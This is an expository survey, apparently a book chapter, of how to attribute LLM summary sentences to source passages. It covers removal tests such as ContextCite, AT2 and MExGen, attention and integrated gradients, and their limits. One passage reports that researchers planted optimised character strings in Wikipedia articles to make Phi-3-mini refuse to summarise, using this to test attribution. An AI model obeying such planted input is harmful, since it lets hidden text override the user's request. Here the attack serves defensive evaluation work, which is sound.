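Fact substitution tests one detail at a time. To learn how much a whole passage mattered to a summary sentence, an experimenter can delete the passage and have the model rescore the sentence. The model writes nothing new. It only computes, token by token, how probable the original sentence is when the source is shorter. The passage's contribution is the resulting change in probability:

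$$c(s) = \log p(a \mid x, q, y_{<a}) - \log p(a \mid x_{\setminus s}, q, y_{<a})$$

Here a is the summary sentence, x is the source, x_{\setminus s} is the source without passage s, q is the request for a summary, and y_{<a} is the part of the summary before the sentence. Because of the logarithms, a fall in the sentence's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 gives the same contribution, 2.3, as a fall from 0.05 to 0.005.

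Unlike the result of a text comparison, contributions can differ between two models that wrote identical summaries of the same source.

### Leave-one-out removal

The simplest procedure, leave-one-out, deletes each source sentence in turn. With invented probabilities, it might give these results for sentence A ("The top floor of the Eiffel Tower, built in 1889, will close for six weeks"):

| Sentence removed | Probability of A | Contribution |
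|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | |
| S1 (the closure) | 0.01 | 3.9 |
| S2 (six weeks) | 0.05 | 2.3 |
| S3 (the unions) | 0.5 | 0 |
| S4 (refunds) | 0.5 | 0 |

The perplexity gain that Suhara and Alikaniotis tested is the same procedure on a different scale. The procedure requires one model run per source sentence, which takes a lot of computation for a long report. It also removes only one sentence at a time, so it cannot detect effects that appear only when two sentences are both missing.

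### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, remove many sentences at once and work out afterwards which ones mattered. Their method has four steps:

1. Pick a random subset of the source sentences, keeping each with probability 1/2. A vector v records the choice, with 1 for a sentence that stays and 0 for one that goes.
2. Compute the score f(v) = p(response | remaining source, query), which is the probability that the model would write the original text from what is left. To explain a single summary sentence, the score covers only that sentence and treats the earlier part of the summary as given.
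3. Repeat this for a number of subsets, such as 32.
4. Fit a simple formula that predicts the scores from the vectors, and use its weights as the attributions.

The formula is linear, so each sentence adds a fixed amount whenever it is present. A linear formula can produce values outside the 0-to-1 range of probabilities, so ContextCite first converts the probabilities to log-odds, log(f / (1 − f)). The table continues the invented example with five subsets.

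| Sentences kept | v | f(v) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S4 | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| S1, S3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.05 | −2.9 |
| S2, S3, S4 | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| S2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.01 | −4.6 |
| S4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.0005 | −7.6 |

A formula that fits these scores well is

$$\text{log-odds} \approx -7.6 + 4.6\,v_1 + 3.0\,v_2 + 0\,v_3 + 0\,v_4$$

For the second row it predicts −7.6 + 4.6 = −3.0, close to the actual −2.9. The attributions for A are therefore 4.6 for S1, 3.0 for S2, and 0 for S3 and S4.

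ContextCite finds the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\min_{w,\,b} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(g(v_i) - b - w \cdot v_i\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

Here g(v_i) is the log-odds for subset i, b is the constant and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty slightly shrinks the large weights and sets many small ones to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that usually only a few source sentences change the probability of a given statement by a factor of two or more, so this penalty suits summaries. If k of d sentences matter, the number of subsets needed grows roughly with k log d, so a much longer source needs only a few more subsets. In one of their examples, 32 subsets were enough for a source of 98 sentences.

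The method still takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the summary, although the same set of runs can be used for every sentence in it. It saves computation over leave-one-out on longer documents but not on news, where the test articles had 32.4 sentences on average.

### How well the scores predict removal

To test summarisation, Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini to summarise up to 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles in at most three sentences each. To evaluate each attribution method, they deleted the one, three or five sentences it ranked highest and measured how far the log-probability of the summary sentence fell. They also deleted random sets of sentences and checked whether the method's scores correctly ranked the effects. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, sentence embeddings, gradients and average attention weights. It also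 did better in a smaller test with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.

A method scores well on both measures if it predicts the effects of removing passages. ContextCite is fitted to predict those effects, whereas an embedding only measures how similar two sentences are. The comparison therefore shows that ContextCite can predict the effects well from 32 subsets, but not that the effects reveal how the model wrote the summary.

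Better evidence on that point comes from tests in which the researchers planted the cause of the output. They inserted strings of characters into Wikipedia articles, optimised to make Phi-3-mini refuse a request for a brief summary. The model refused for only 22 of 1,000 articles, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in about 85% of those cases. In a different attack on Llama-3-8B, not specific to summaries, ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases.

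In one apparent failure, on an article about Tupper Lake in New York, the method ranked a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire above the planted sentence. But Phi-3-mini refused that article even without the planted text. No sentence in the article supports a refusal, so an entailment check could not have found the cause.

These tests favour the method because a single passage had a large effect, whereas an ordinary summary sentence can draw on several passages. Llama-3-8B began one summary by reporting that a director of the betting firm 666Bet had been arrested at Heathrow, along with six others, in a £21m fraud investigation. ContextCite gave a score of 34.3 to the source sentence about his arrest, 19.1 to the article's opening, 18.4 to a sentence about the six others and 10.8 to a picture caption that repeated the opening.

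### Cheaper and finer attributions

ContextCite starts afresh with every summary. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoid this with AT2, which learns from removals once and then needs no more of them. It uses the model's attention heads, components that each assign weights to earlier tokens while the model writes. AT2 learns how far to rely on each head:

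$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\,\mathrm{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

Attn_{lh}(s) is the attention of head h in layer l to passage s, averaged over the tokens of the summary sentence. The coefficient θ_{lh} is high for a head whose attention helps predict the effect of removing a passage.

Training AT2 took 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 runs of the model. ContextCite would need the same number of runs to explain 2,000 summaries. After training, scoring a new summary with AT2 took less than half as long as one run. AT2 did about as well as making new removals for each example on tasks including CNN/DailyMail summaries, even for a model whose average attention weights did poorly. It also worked when its training examples came from a general collection of instructions. AT2's scores predict the effects of removal, so any flaw in removal as a measure of the model's process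 also applies to AT2.

In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a system called MExGen to address two other problems. One is that whole sentences are often too coarse a unit. S1, for example, contains a date, a place and a reason. MExGen scores sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases and scores those. In one of their examples, the phrases it picked out included "M54", the name of a road that the summary called only a motorway.

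The other problem is that many commercial models return text without probabilities. MExGen can instead have the model write a new summary from the shortened source and measure how much it differs from the original summary. A passage scores high if removing it changes the summary a lot.

MExGen also removes only a few units at a time, while ContextCite removes about half the source. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested three versions of MExGen, including leave-one-out and C-LIME, which fits a linear formula as ContextCite does. They deleted the highest-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured the effect on the summary. Higher numbers in the table mean a method found more influential text. PartitionSHAP is an older removal method.

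| Collection and model | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSum, Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSum, Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, DistilBART | 13.5 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail, Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.1 | 22.1 |

Only numbers in the same row are comparable, and all the models are small or old by current standards. Leave-one-out is within 0.5 points of C-LIME in every row, so for a short news article, the choice of removal method seems to matter less than splitting the important sentences into phrases.

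### Removing the whole source

An earlier line of work removed the entire article. Xu and Durrett did this when they compared BART with two versions that had no article to read, the summariser itself and the general language model it came from. For each token, their distance measure adds up the differences between two sets of predictions over the whole vocabulary:

$$D(P, Q) = \sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

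The distance between two predictions runs from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they have nothing in common. A token counted as language-model-like if both versions were within 0.5 of the full summariser, and as source-dependent if both were more than 0.5 away.

The two versions sometimes made different predictions. After "Gail Scott was desperate to emulate Kylie", the general language model gave "Jenner" a probability of 0.99, while the summariser without its article predicted the start of "Minogue". The article said "Jenner", but Xu and Durrett suspected memorisation because the general model had given the name such a high probability without the article. They searched a public collection of web text from the same months and found 512 of the 11,490 CNN/DailyMail test examples in it, although they could not confirm what BART had been trained on.

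Removing the whole source at once cannot show which passage a source-dependent word came from. Xu and Durrett analyzed those words with finer-grained methods, including one that masks single words or removes single sentences.

### When two passages contain the same fact

Removing one passage at a time can miss a passage that the model used. Suppose the news item had a fifth sentence, "Repairs should be finished six weeks after they begin, the operator said." If either S2 or the new sentence is deleted, the model can get the duration from the other. Leave-one-out would then give both sentences a score near zero, even if deleting both cut the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.05.

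Xu and Durrett's BART example shows the same effect with a single word. The summary, about the London mayoral election, began with David Cameron's name. When BART was given only the word "minister" from the article, the probability of "Cameron" rose from 0.01 to 0.90. When they hid only that word, the probability stayed at 0.99. The word was enough to produce the name, but so were other clues in the article.

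ContextCite copes better with a single repetition because it removes many passages at once. Both copies of the duration are missing from about a quarter of its subsets. If either copy alone has the full effect of S2, an ordinary linear fit gives each a weight of 1.5, half of the 3.0 that S2 had alone. These weights wrongly imply that deleting one copy would matter, but they show that both are relevant. With five copies, only one subset in 32 lacks them all, so each copy's weight falls to about 0.2, and LASSO may well set it to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected the linear formula to fail when many passages contain the same information, and suggested checking its predictions on subsets held back from the fitting.

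Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide credit more evenly. A passage's Shapley value is its average effect when passages are added one by one in every possible order, so five copies would get 0.6 each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to divide a summary's value among its source documents. It approximates the values because calculating them exactly takes too much computation when there are many documents. An equal share is a reasonable rule for paying publishers, but it does not show which copy the model used.

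Repetition is common in the material people most want summarised. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same query tend to overlap. Repetition can also distort the data used to test attribution methods. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark of questions about long visual documents, in which the evidence for each answer was identified by masking parts of a page. The benchmark kept 78 of 115 questions whose answer appeared only once, but only 11 of 30 whose answer also appeared elsewhere. Some of that loss was deliberate, because the benchmark filters out ambiguous cases.

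The model's memory can also duplicate information in a source passage. If a model already knows that the Eiffel Tower dates from 1889, deleting S1 will barely change the probability of the date, even if the model used S1 to produce it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues warn that a passage can therefore support a statement and still get a low score. This problem may also help explain why ContextCite did no better than chance at separating remembered numbers from copied ones in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues.

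A low score is therefore weak evidence that the model did not use a passage. An experimenter can improve the test by using an entailment check to find passages that contain the same fact, then removing them together. This does not help if the model memorized the fact during training, because it can still produce the fact after the passages are removed.

### Damage caused by the removal

A high score can mislead too, because deleting a passage may make the remaining text unclear or change its meaning. Without S1, the news item opens with "The operator expects the work to take six weeks", and the reader doesn't know what the work is. Part of the fall in A's probability may come from S2 becoming hard to interpret. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which the meaning changes: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence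 makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

The shortened text may also be unlike anything in the model's training. Xu and Durrett acknowledge that their inputs were unnatural, but found that BART still performed well with partial articles and even with no article at all. Their comparison of attribution methods gave similar results whether they removed whole sentences or hid isolated words. This somewhat supports their ranking of the methods, but a particular sentence's score could still reflect how unnatural the text became when the sentence was removed.

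Researchers have tried less disruptive forms of removal. Xu and Durrett replaced single words with a mask token instead of deleting them, and AT2 leaves the text in place but blocks the model's attention to the part being tested. MExGen's small deletions keep most of the context intact, but they are less likely to remove every copy of a repeated fact at once.

### Rescoring a sentence and writing a new one

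The probability of a fixed sentence is a narrow measure because it covers only that sentence's exact wording. Suppose that without S4, the model would write "Ticket holders can get their money back" instead of sentence B. The probability of B would fall sharply, although the meaning had hardly changed. Removing a passage might also leave the probability of A unchanged while the rest of the summary changed completely.

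Rescoring also holds the earlier part of the summary fixed. When the model rescores B without S1, sentence A still names the Eiffel Tower. "The Paris landmark" therefore keeps most of its probability, and S1 appears to contribute little to B. If the model rewrote the whole summary without S1, it might not mention the tower. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a model writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age depends on the source only through the first statement, so their method may find no source for it.

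MExGen can measure a passage's contribution either by rescoring the original summary or by comparing it with a new one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ranked source passages both ways for XSum summaries by DistilBART, a compressed version of BART. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43 to 0.58, depending on how they compared the old and new summaries. Rankings from the different comparison methods correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95. A passage's rank therefore depends substantially on whether "contribution" means its effect on the original words or on what the model would write instead.

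Neither definition is wrong, but people may prefer the one that looks more sensible. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed both kinds of explanation to 88 machine learning practitioners. The explanations based on new summaries used BERTScore to measure similarity of meaning. Fifty-seven percent of participants thought these better explained how the model had produced the summary, compared with 35% for rescoring. Yet rescoring had performed best across the automated tests. The participants could not see the model's computation, so their answers measure how plausible they found the explanations.

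### What a contribution leaves open

Even an accurate contribution score does not show how the model used a passage. S2 scores 3.0 for sentence A, but it could get that score whether the model copied the duration, paraphrased it or misread an estimate as a promise. A reader can see that sentence A drops "expects" by comparing it with S2, but not from the score.

Xu and Durrett found an error in BART's summary of an article about Charlotte Dujardin, an Olympic dressage rider. BART wrote that she was retiring, when it was her horse that was about to retire. They traced part of the wording to a pair of source sentences, one of which correctly stated that the next Olympics would be the horse's last, so the model got the fact wrong even though it had relied on the right passage.

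Testing more removals would not establish how the model produced the sentence. The function f(v) describes only how the output probability depends on the input, and two models with different internal computations could have the same f(v) for every possible subset. Removal can still rule out many explanations that identical outputs leave open. For example, a model that ignored S2 and recalled the duration from memory would have a different f(v). To choose among the remaining explanations, a researcher has to examine the model's internal computations.

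### Whether contributions help to predict a model

An explanation that captures how a model works should help an observer predict what the model will do. Researchers call this property simulatability. In *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Urban (2026) tested simulatability on summaries, using a language model as the observer.

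The judge, an 8-billion-parameter model called Selene-1-Mini, saw three example articles with DistilBART's summaries of them. It then received a new article with five summaries and had to pick DistilBART's. The other four came from Llama-3-8B, Flan-T5, the journalist who wrote the article's original summary, and an unrelated article. In the second phase, the examples also listed the sentences or phrases that MExGen identified as most influential. The table gives the percentage of times the judge chose each summary, averaged over three runs on 200 articles.

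| Summary chosen | No attributions | Top two sentences | Top two phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART (correct) | 6.2 | 6.8 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 84.5 | 82.5 | 82.8 |
| Journalist | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Flan-T5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Unrelated article | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions made no clear difference. But the judge was right far less often than the 20% expected from guessing, because it nearly always chose Llama-3's longer, more detailed summary. In one case it described the target style as concise and free of embellishment, then picked the longest summary. Urban attributes this to the judge's training, which rewarded it for preferring fluent, detailed text. A judge that disregards the example summaries will probably disregard their attributions too, however faithful, so we can learn little about MExGen from this result.

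A control experiment without Llama-3's summaries gives a fairer comparison. The judge identified DistilBART's summary 32.2% of the time without attributions and 34.6% of the time with the top two sentences. Guessing would give 25%. The gain from adding attributions is smaller than the variation between runs, and the judge still chose the journalist's summary more often than the correct one.

The task may also have been a poor match for this type of explanation. Competent news summarisers tend to draw on the same opening sentences, so knowing which sentences influenced DistilBART does little to distinguish it from the others. Influential phrases could even suggest the wrong model. For an article about a drugs raid, MExGen's top phrases included "The boys, aged 13, 15, and 16". DistilBART had turned this into "three teenage boys", while Llama-3's summary repeated the ages. A judge that looked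 for the influential phrases in the summaries would have wrongly chosen Llama-3's.

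## Attention weights and gradients as explanations

Removal tests need only a model's inputs and outputs, but they require running the model many times. Saliency methods usually take less computation and score the source's words using numbers from inside the model. Some use attention weights, which the model computes anyway as it writes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input.

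### From attention weights to a highlight map

A language model represents every token as a list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives the current token a query vector and every available token a key vector, then compares them. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, write the attention weight from position q to position j as

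$$A(q,j) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)[q,j]$$

Here QK^⊤ contains the dot products of the queries and keys, and d_k is the number of entries in each vector. Softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose that, as the model writes "six", one head gives four source words scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The head mixes information from the four words in these proportions, but the weights don't determine what later layers do with that information.

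Even a small model such as LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers of 32 heads, which makes 512 sets of weights for every token it writes. A program has to combine them to produce a highlight map. In their study of clinical summaries, Yan and colleagues average the weights over all layers and heads, then add up the averages within each source sentence. With invented numbers, four words of sentence A might give this result:

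| Word in A | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| close | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| six | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| weeks | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The remaining attention goes to the instruction and to words already written. The program assigns each word to its highest-scoring source sentence, then highlights every sentence with a large enough share of the words. Here it would highlight S1 and S2.

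Other programs combine the weights differently. *Attention with Dependency Parsing Augmentation for Fine-Grained Attribution* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a single layer just above the middle of the model and keeps only the two source tokens with the highest weights for each word. It also discards isolated tokens, because models often put a lot of attention on punctuation and the marker that opens the text, whatever the text is about. Two programs can therefore link the same summary to different source tokens, even when they use the same model.

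### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the model's score for an output changes as the numbers representing an input word change slightly. The gradient can be close to zero even for an important word. For example, if several clues have pushed a probability close to 1, a slight change to any one of them will barely affect that probability.

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a straight path from an uninformative baseline to the actual input. For text, the baseline can be a list of zeros in place of each word's embedding. The score of input i is

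$$A_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where f is the model score to be explained, x is the input, x₀ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The method has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the total change in f:

$$\sum_i A_i = f(x) - f(x_0)$$

For a small example, let a and b represent S1 and S2, with 0 for absent and 1 for present, and suppose that the model's score for sentence A is f(a, b) = 2a + 3ab. S2 helps only when S1 is also there to explain what will close. Along the path, a and b both equal α, so the gradients are 2 + 3α for a and 3α for b:

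$$A_a = \int_0^1 (2 + 3\alpha)\, d\alpha = 3.5 \qquad A_b = \int_0^1 3\alpha\, d\alpha = 1.5$$

These scores add up to 5, which is f(1, 1) − f(0, 0). Leave-one-out would give S1 a score of 5 and S2 a score of 3, because it counts their joint effect twice. Integrated gradients splits that effect equally between the two.

In practice, a program scores every number in each token's embedding, adds up the scores for each token, and approximates the integral in a limited number of steps. The points along the path do not correspond to real words. The result may also be far from complete. Nguyen tested the method on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. With 50 steps, the scores missed the true total by a median of 121%, because the choice of sub-networks kept changing along the path. Holding that choice fixed cut the error to 37%,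 and also increasing the number of steps to 200 cut it to 17%.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that noise can also accumulate over longer outputs, as a program computes gradients for one generated token after another.

### Influence is not support

Unlike source checking, saliency methods need access to the model's internals, which companies rarely provide for commercial models. Their advantage is that the scores can differ between two models that wrote identical summaries, just as the contribution of each part of the input can differ.

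However, like contributions, the scores do not show whether a passage supports a sentence. The table of attention weights links "six" and "weeks" to S2, but one still has to read S2 to notice the missing "expects".

### The dispute over attention

By 2019, many researchers were using attention weights to show which words had led a model to its output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified. They reasoned that if the weights explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the output. Most of their experiments used classifiers and question-answering systems built on BiLSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions.

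Attention and gradients agreed only weakly. On film reviews, their rank correlation was about 0.37 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship), compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. One likely reason is that a BiLSTM's representation of a word already includes information from its neighbours, so a high weight at one position may not reflect the word there.

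Jain and Wallace also found very different weights that gave the same output. In one negative review, the model put high attention on "waste". They constructed weights that favoured "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Shuffling the original weights at random changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence of weak agreement but objected to the constructed attention weights. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, although the rest of the model had been trained to work with the original ones. They had not shown that any trained model would produce the altered weights itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation is not false just because another is possible.

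Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. On one set of news articles, a model that weighted every word equally scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the normal model, so altering the weights there proved little. On other datasets, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions with attention weights as different as possible. This worked, but the weights could not differ as much as those Jain and Wallace had constructed.

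The altered weights were also less useful. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the weights in a simple model that processed each word separately. On film reviews, the model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the altered ones. The original weights had therefore captured information about which words mattered for the task.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation, but that their results should worry anyone who treats it as the only faithful explanation of a prediction. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a later mathematical analysis, notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments. Neither side tested summarisers or large language models.

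### Evidence from language models

Dangal and Shakya examined this dispute in models that generate text. They raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which increased the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. The change had no effect on how well GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B used earlier text, appeared to harm LLaMA-3.2-3B, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B. They conclude that such tokens matter because of the information the model has stored at their positions rather than how much attention they get. But they changed every head by the same amount, used small models, and confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions apart. Attention to content words in particular heads could still matter a great deal.

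Researchers can test an explanation better when they already know what the model used. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave five models passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. One passage placed the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. If a model answered "Ankara", it had used the passage, so an accurate explanation method should rank the passage's words higher than when the model answered from memory.

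Average attention and integrated gradients both did poorly in most of these tests. A method that selected the attention heads most important for using the passage did best. All the methods became less accurate as passages grew longer, and all were biased by position when there were two. The attention-based methods tended to favour the earlier passage, and integrated gradients the later one. A highlight map of a multi-document summary could therefore partly reflect the order of the documents.

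These results fit the earlier evidence from summaries. In SourceSum, cross-attention was worse at finding the source sentences than a method that ignored the summary. But AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head, predicted the effects of removal well. Averaging the heads can apparently hide the useful ones.

Even so, average attention sometimes works well. Ding and colleagues used it to find the passage that each part of an answer came from, then removed that passage and measured how much the log-probability of that part fell. Their full method also adds the attention from grammatically related words. For instance, when the model writes "one" in "one million dollars in 2012", it has not yet written "2012", so the attention at "one" alone may not identify the right year. The table shows results for answers written by Qwen2 7B.

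| Passage removed | Fall in log-probability |
|---|---|
| Random passage | 0.81 |
| Chosen by Qwen2's attention | 4.08 |
| Chosen by the full method, with Qwen2's attention | 6.17 |
| Chosen by the full method, with Llama 2's attention | 6.18 |
| Passage with the largest effect | 6.41 |

The full method almost always found a passage that mattered. Qwen2 wrote the answers, but the method worked just as well with Llama 2's attention weights, which cannot be a record of how Qwen2 wrote them. A simpler explanation is that attention in both models is good at finding the passage that contains the stated fact, and that this passage usually matters to whichever model writes the answer. Most answers copied words directly from the passages, which makes the right passage easier to find than it would be for an abstractive summary.

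Neither attention nor gradients consistently perform better. In *ICE* (2026), gradients scored 73.4% and attention 59.6% on a test of faithfulness for one model in French, but attention scored slightly higher for another model in German. The results also depended on how the test altered the text.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what some attribution scores can reveal. The theorem covers complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. Linear means that if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

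The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output would respond if one input changed within some range of its actual value. Suppose two models each have a single input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. The first model outputs the input unchanged. The second model's output rises to 1.5 when the input is 0.75, then falls steadily, reaching 1 when the input is 1. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, so completeness gives the input a score of 1 in both models. But a slight increase in the input would raise the first output and lower the second, and the user cannot tell from the score which model they have.

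Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any two behaviours the user wants to tell apart. For every test that relies only on the scores,

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports its absence. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. No test based on these scores can guarantee a better result than a coin toss, which has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5.

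The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and the set of possible models must include functions that behave in either way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet the second condition.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so a method could still work well on a particular model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five tabular and three image datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment, but none of the experiments used a language model.

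The theorem leaves several options open. Scores are reliable for linear models, plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and extra knowledge about the model may help. A user can also run the model many times. In one example, about 20,000 runs were enough to detect whether a model responded to changes in ten inputs, with no false alarms and a sensitivity above 90%. Someone who wants to know what a summariser would write if S2 said "eight weeks" can edit S2 and run the summariser again.

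The theorem also does not show that these scores are useless for predicting the effect of removing text, because replacing a word with the baseline takes the input outside the range the theorem covers. In Nguyen's experiments, rankings from integrated gradients beat random rankings for 91% of output tokens when the highest-ranked inputs were removed, even though the scores were far from complete.

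### What a score is supposed to explain

Nguyen argues that an attribution score for a generated text has no clear meaning until the analyst specifies the question. An "Attribution Contract" does this by naming five things: the score to explain, what stays fixed, the output, how the model generates it, and which inputs can receive a share of the score. The following two contracts concern the word "Paris" in sentence B.

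| | What helped to predict the next word? | Which parts of the source mattered? |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability of "Paris" | Log-probability of "Paris" |
| Held fixed | Nothing | Words already written |
| Output | "Paris" | "Paris" |
| Generation | Left to right | Left to right |
| Inputs that can receive a share | Source, instruction and words already written | Source only |

Nguyen describes a hypothetical developer who finds an invented fact in a summary and looks for its cause. An attribution map gives high scores to the summary words just before the invented fact and low scores to the source. The developer concludes that the source played no part in the error and that the model's own preceding text caused it.

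Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. The map used the first contract, so it correctly identified the words that helped predict the next one. For "Paris", these might include "Visitors to the" and "Eiffel Tower" in sentence A. But "Eiffel Tower" is in sentence A because of S1, so a low score for S1 would not mean that the source was irrelevant. To find which source passage was involved, the developer should use the second contract, which scores only the source. The choice of contract affects whether the developer changes how the model selects words or looks for a confusing passage in the source.

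The shares that Nguyen measured on short factual questions also came from the first contract: 29% for the model's own words, 25% for the question, 10% for the system's standing instructions, and 36% for formatting tokens, much of it for the marker that opens the text. When Nguyen held the model's own words fixed, the correlation between the old and new rankings of prompt tokens was 0.63, and only about half of the top five stayed the same. Using a token's probability instead of its logarithm also changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. A map of a summary therefore needs a statement of what it measures.

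Like rescoring in a removal test, the second contract holds sentence A fixed, so it misses any influence that S1 had on "Paris" through "Eiffel Tower". *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that traces such indirect influence. If "Eiffel Tower" received 60% of the score for "Paris", and S1 received 90% of the score for "Eiffel Tower", then S1 would receive 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the score for "Paris" through that path.

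### Attention as a warning in clinical summaries

Yan and colleagues used attention to help clinicians check summaries and to decide which sentences to withhold. They tested Qwen3-8B, a general model, and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, which has additional medical training. The models' attention maps agreed with the reference links far better than embedding matches did.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, made those links by reading the source and each summary sentence and picking the source sentences that the summary sentence drew on. Claude had no access to the summarisers' computations. The high scores therefore support using attention to find relevant passages, but not to explain how the models wrote the summaries. Yan and colleagues did not remove any passages to test their influence, and they describe the evidence from attention as correlational.

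They also calculated a "groundedness" score for each summary sentence. For each token in the sentence, the program takes the total attention on that token's highest-scoring source sentence, then typically averages these totals. The four words in the earlier table would give (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.21) / 4 = 0.24. The idea is that a model's attention will be more spread out when it writes something the source does not support.

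Claude also judged whether the source fully supported each sentence. For HuatuoGPT, a fully supported sentence had a 76.7% chance of scoring higher on groundedness than one that was not. Embedding similarity did about as well, at 76.4%. For Qwen3, the figures were 58.6% for groundedness and 69.7% for similarity, compared with 50% for guessing. Even the 58.6% is a best-case figure, because Yan and colleagues tried six ways of combining the token scores and reported the best one for each model. They attribute HuatuoGPT's better result to its medical training, but the two models also differ in other ways.

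Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share that were fully supported from 61.7% to 72.6%. For every 100 sentences, this withholds about 16 that are not fully supported and 4 that are. The clinician would still see about 22 sentences that are not fully supported among the remaining 80. For Qwen3, withholding sentences raised the share by only two or three percentage points at most withholding rates.

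Attention can also identify the right source passages when the summary sentence misreports them. Of the HuatuoGPT summary sentences for which the model's attention picked exactly the same source sentences as Claude, only 63% were fully supported. In one radiology report, fluid around the right lung had decreased and fluid around the left was unchanged, but Qwen3 summarised both as "stable or decreased". That sentence had a groundedness score of 0.022, the same as the accurate sentence after it.

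## Citations and explanations the model gives of its own output

Analysts use removal tests and saliency scores to explain a model's output. Readers more often rely on explanations from the summarising system itself, such as a citation after each sentence or the model's answer to "Where did you get that?" These are easy to obtain and read. The way the system produces them determines what they reveal about how the model wrote the summary.

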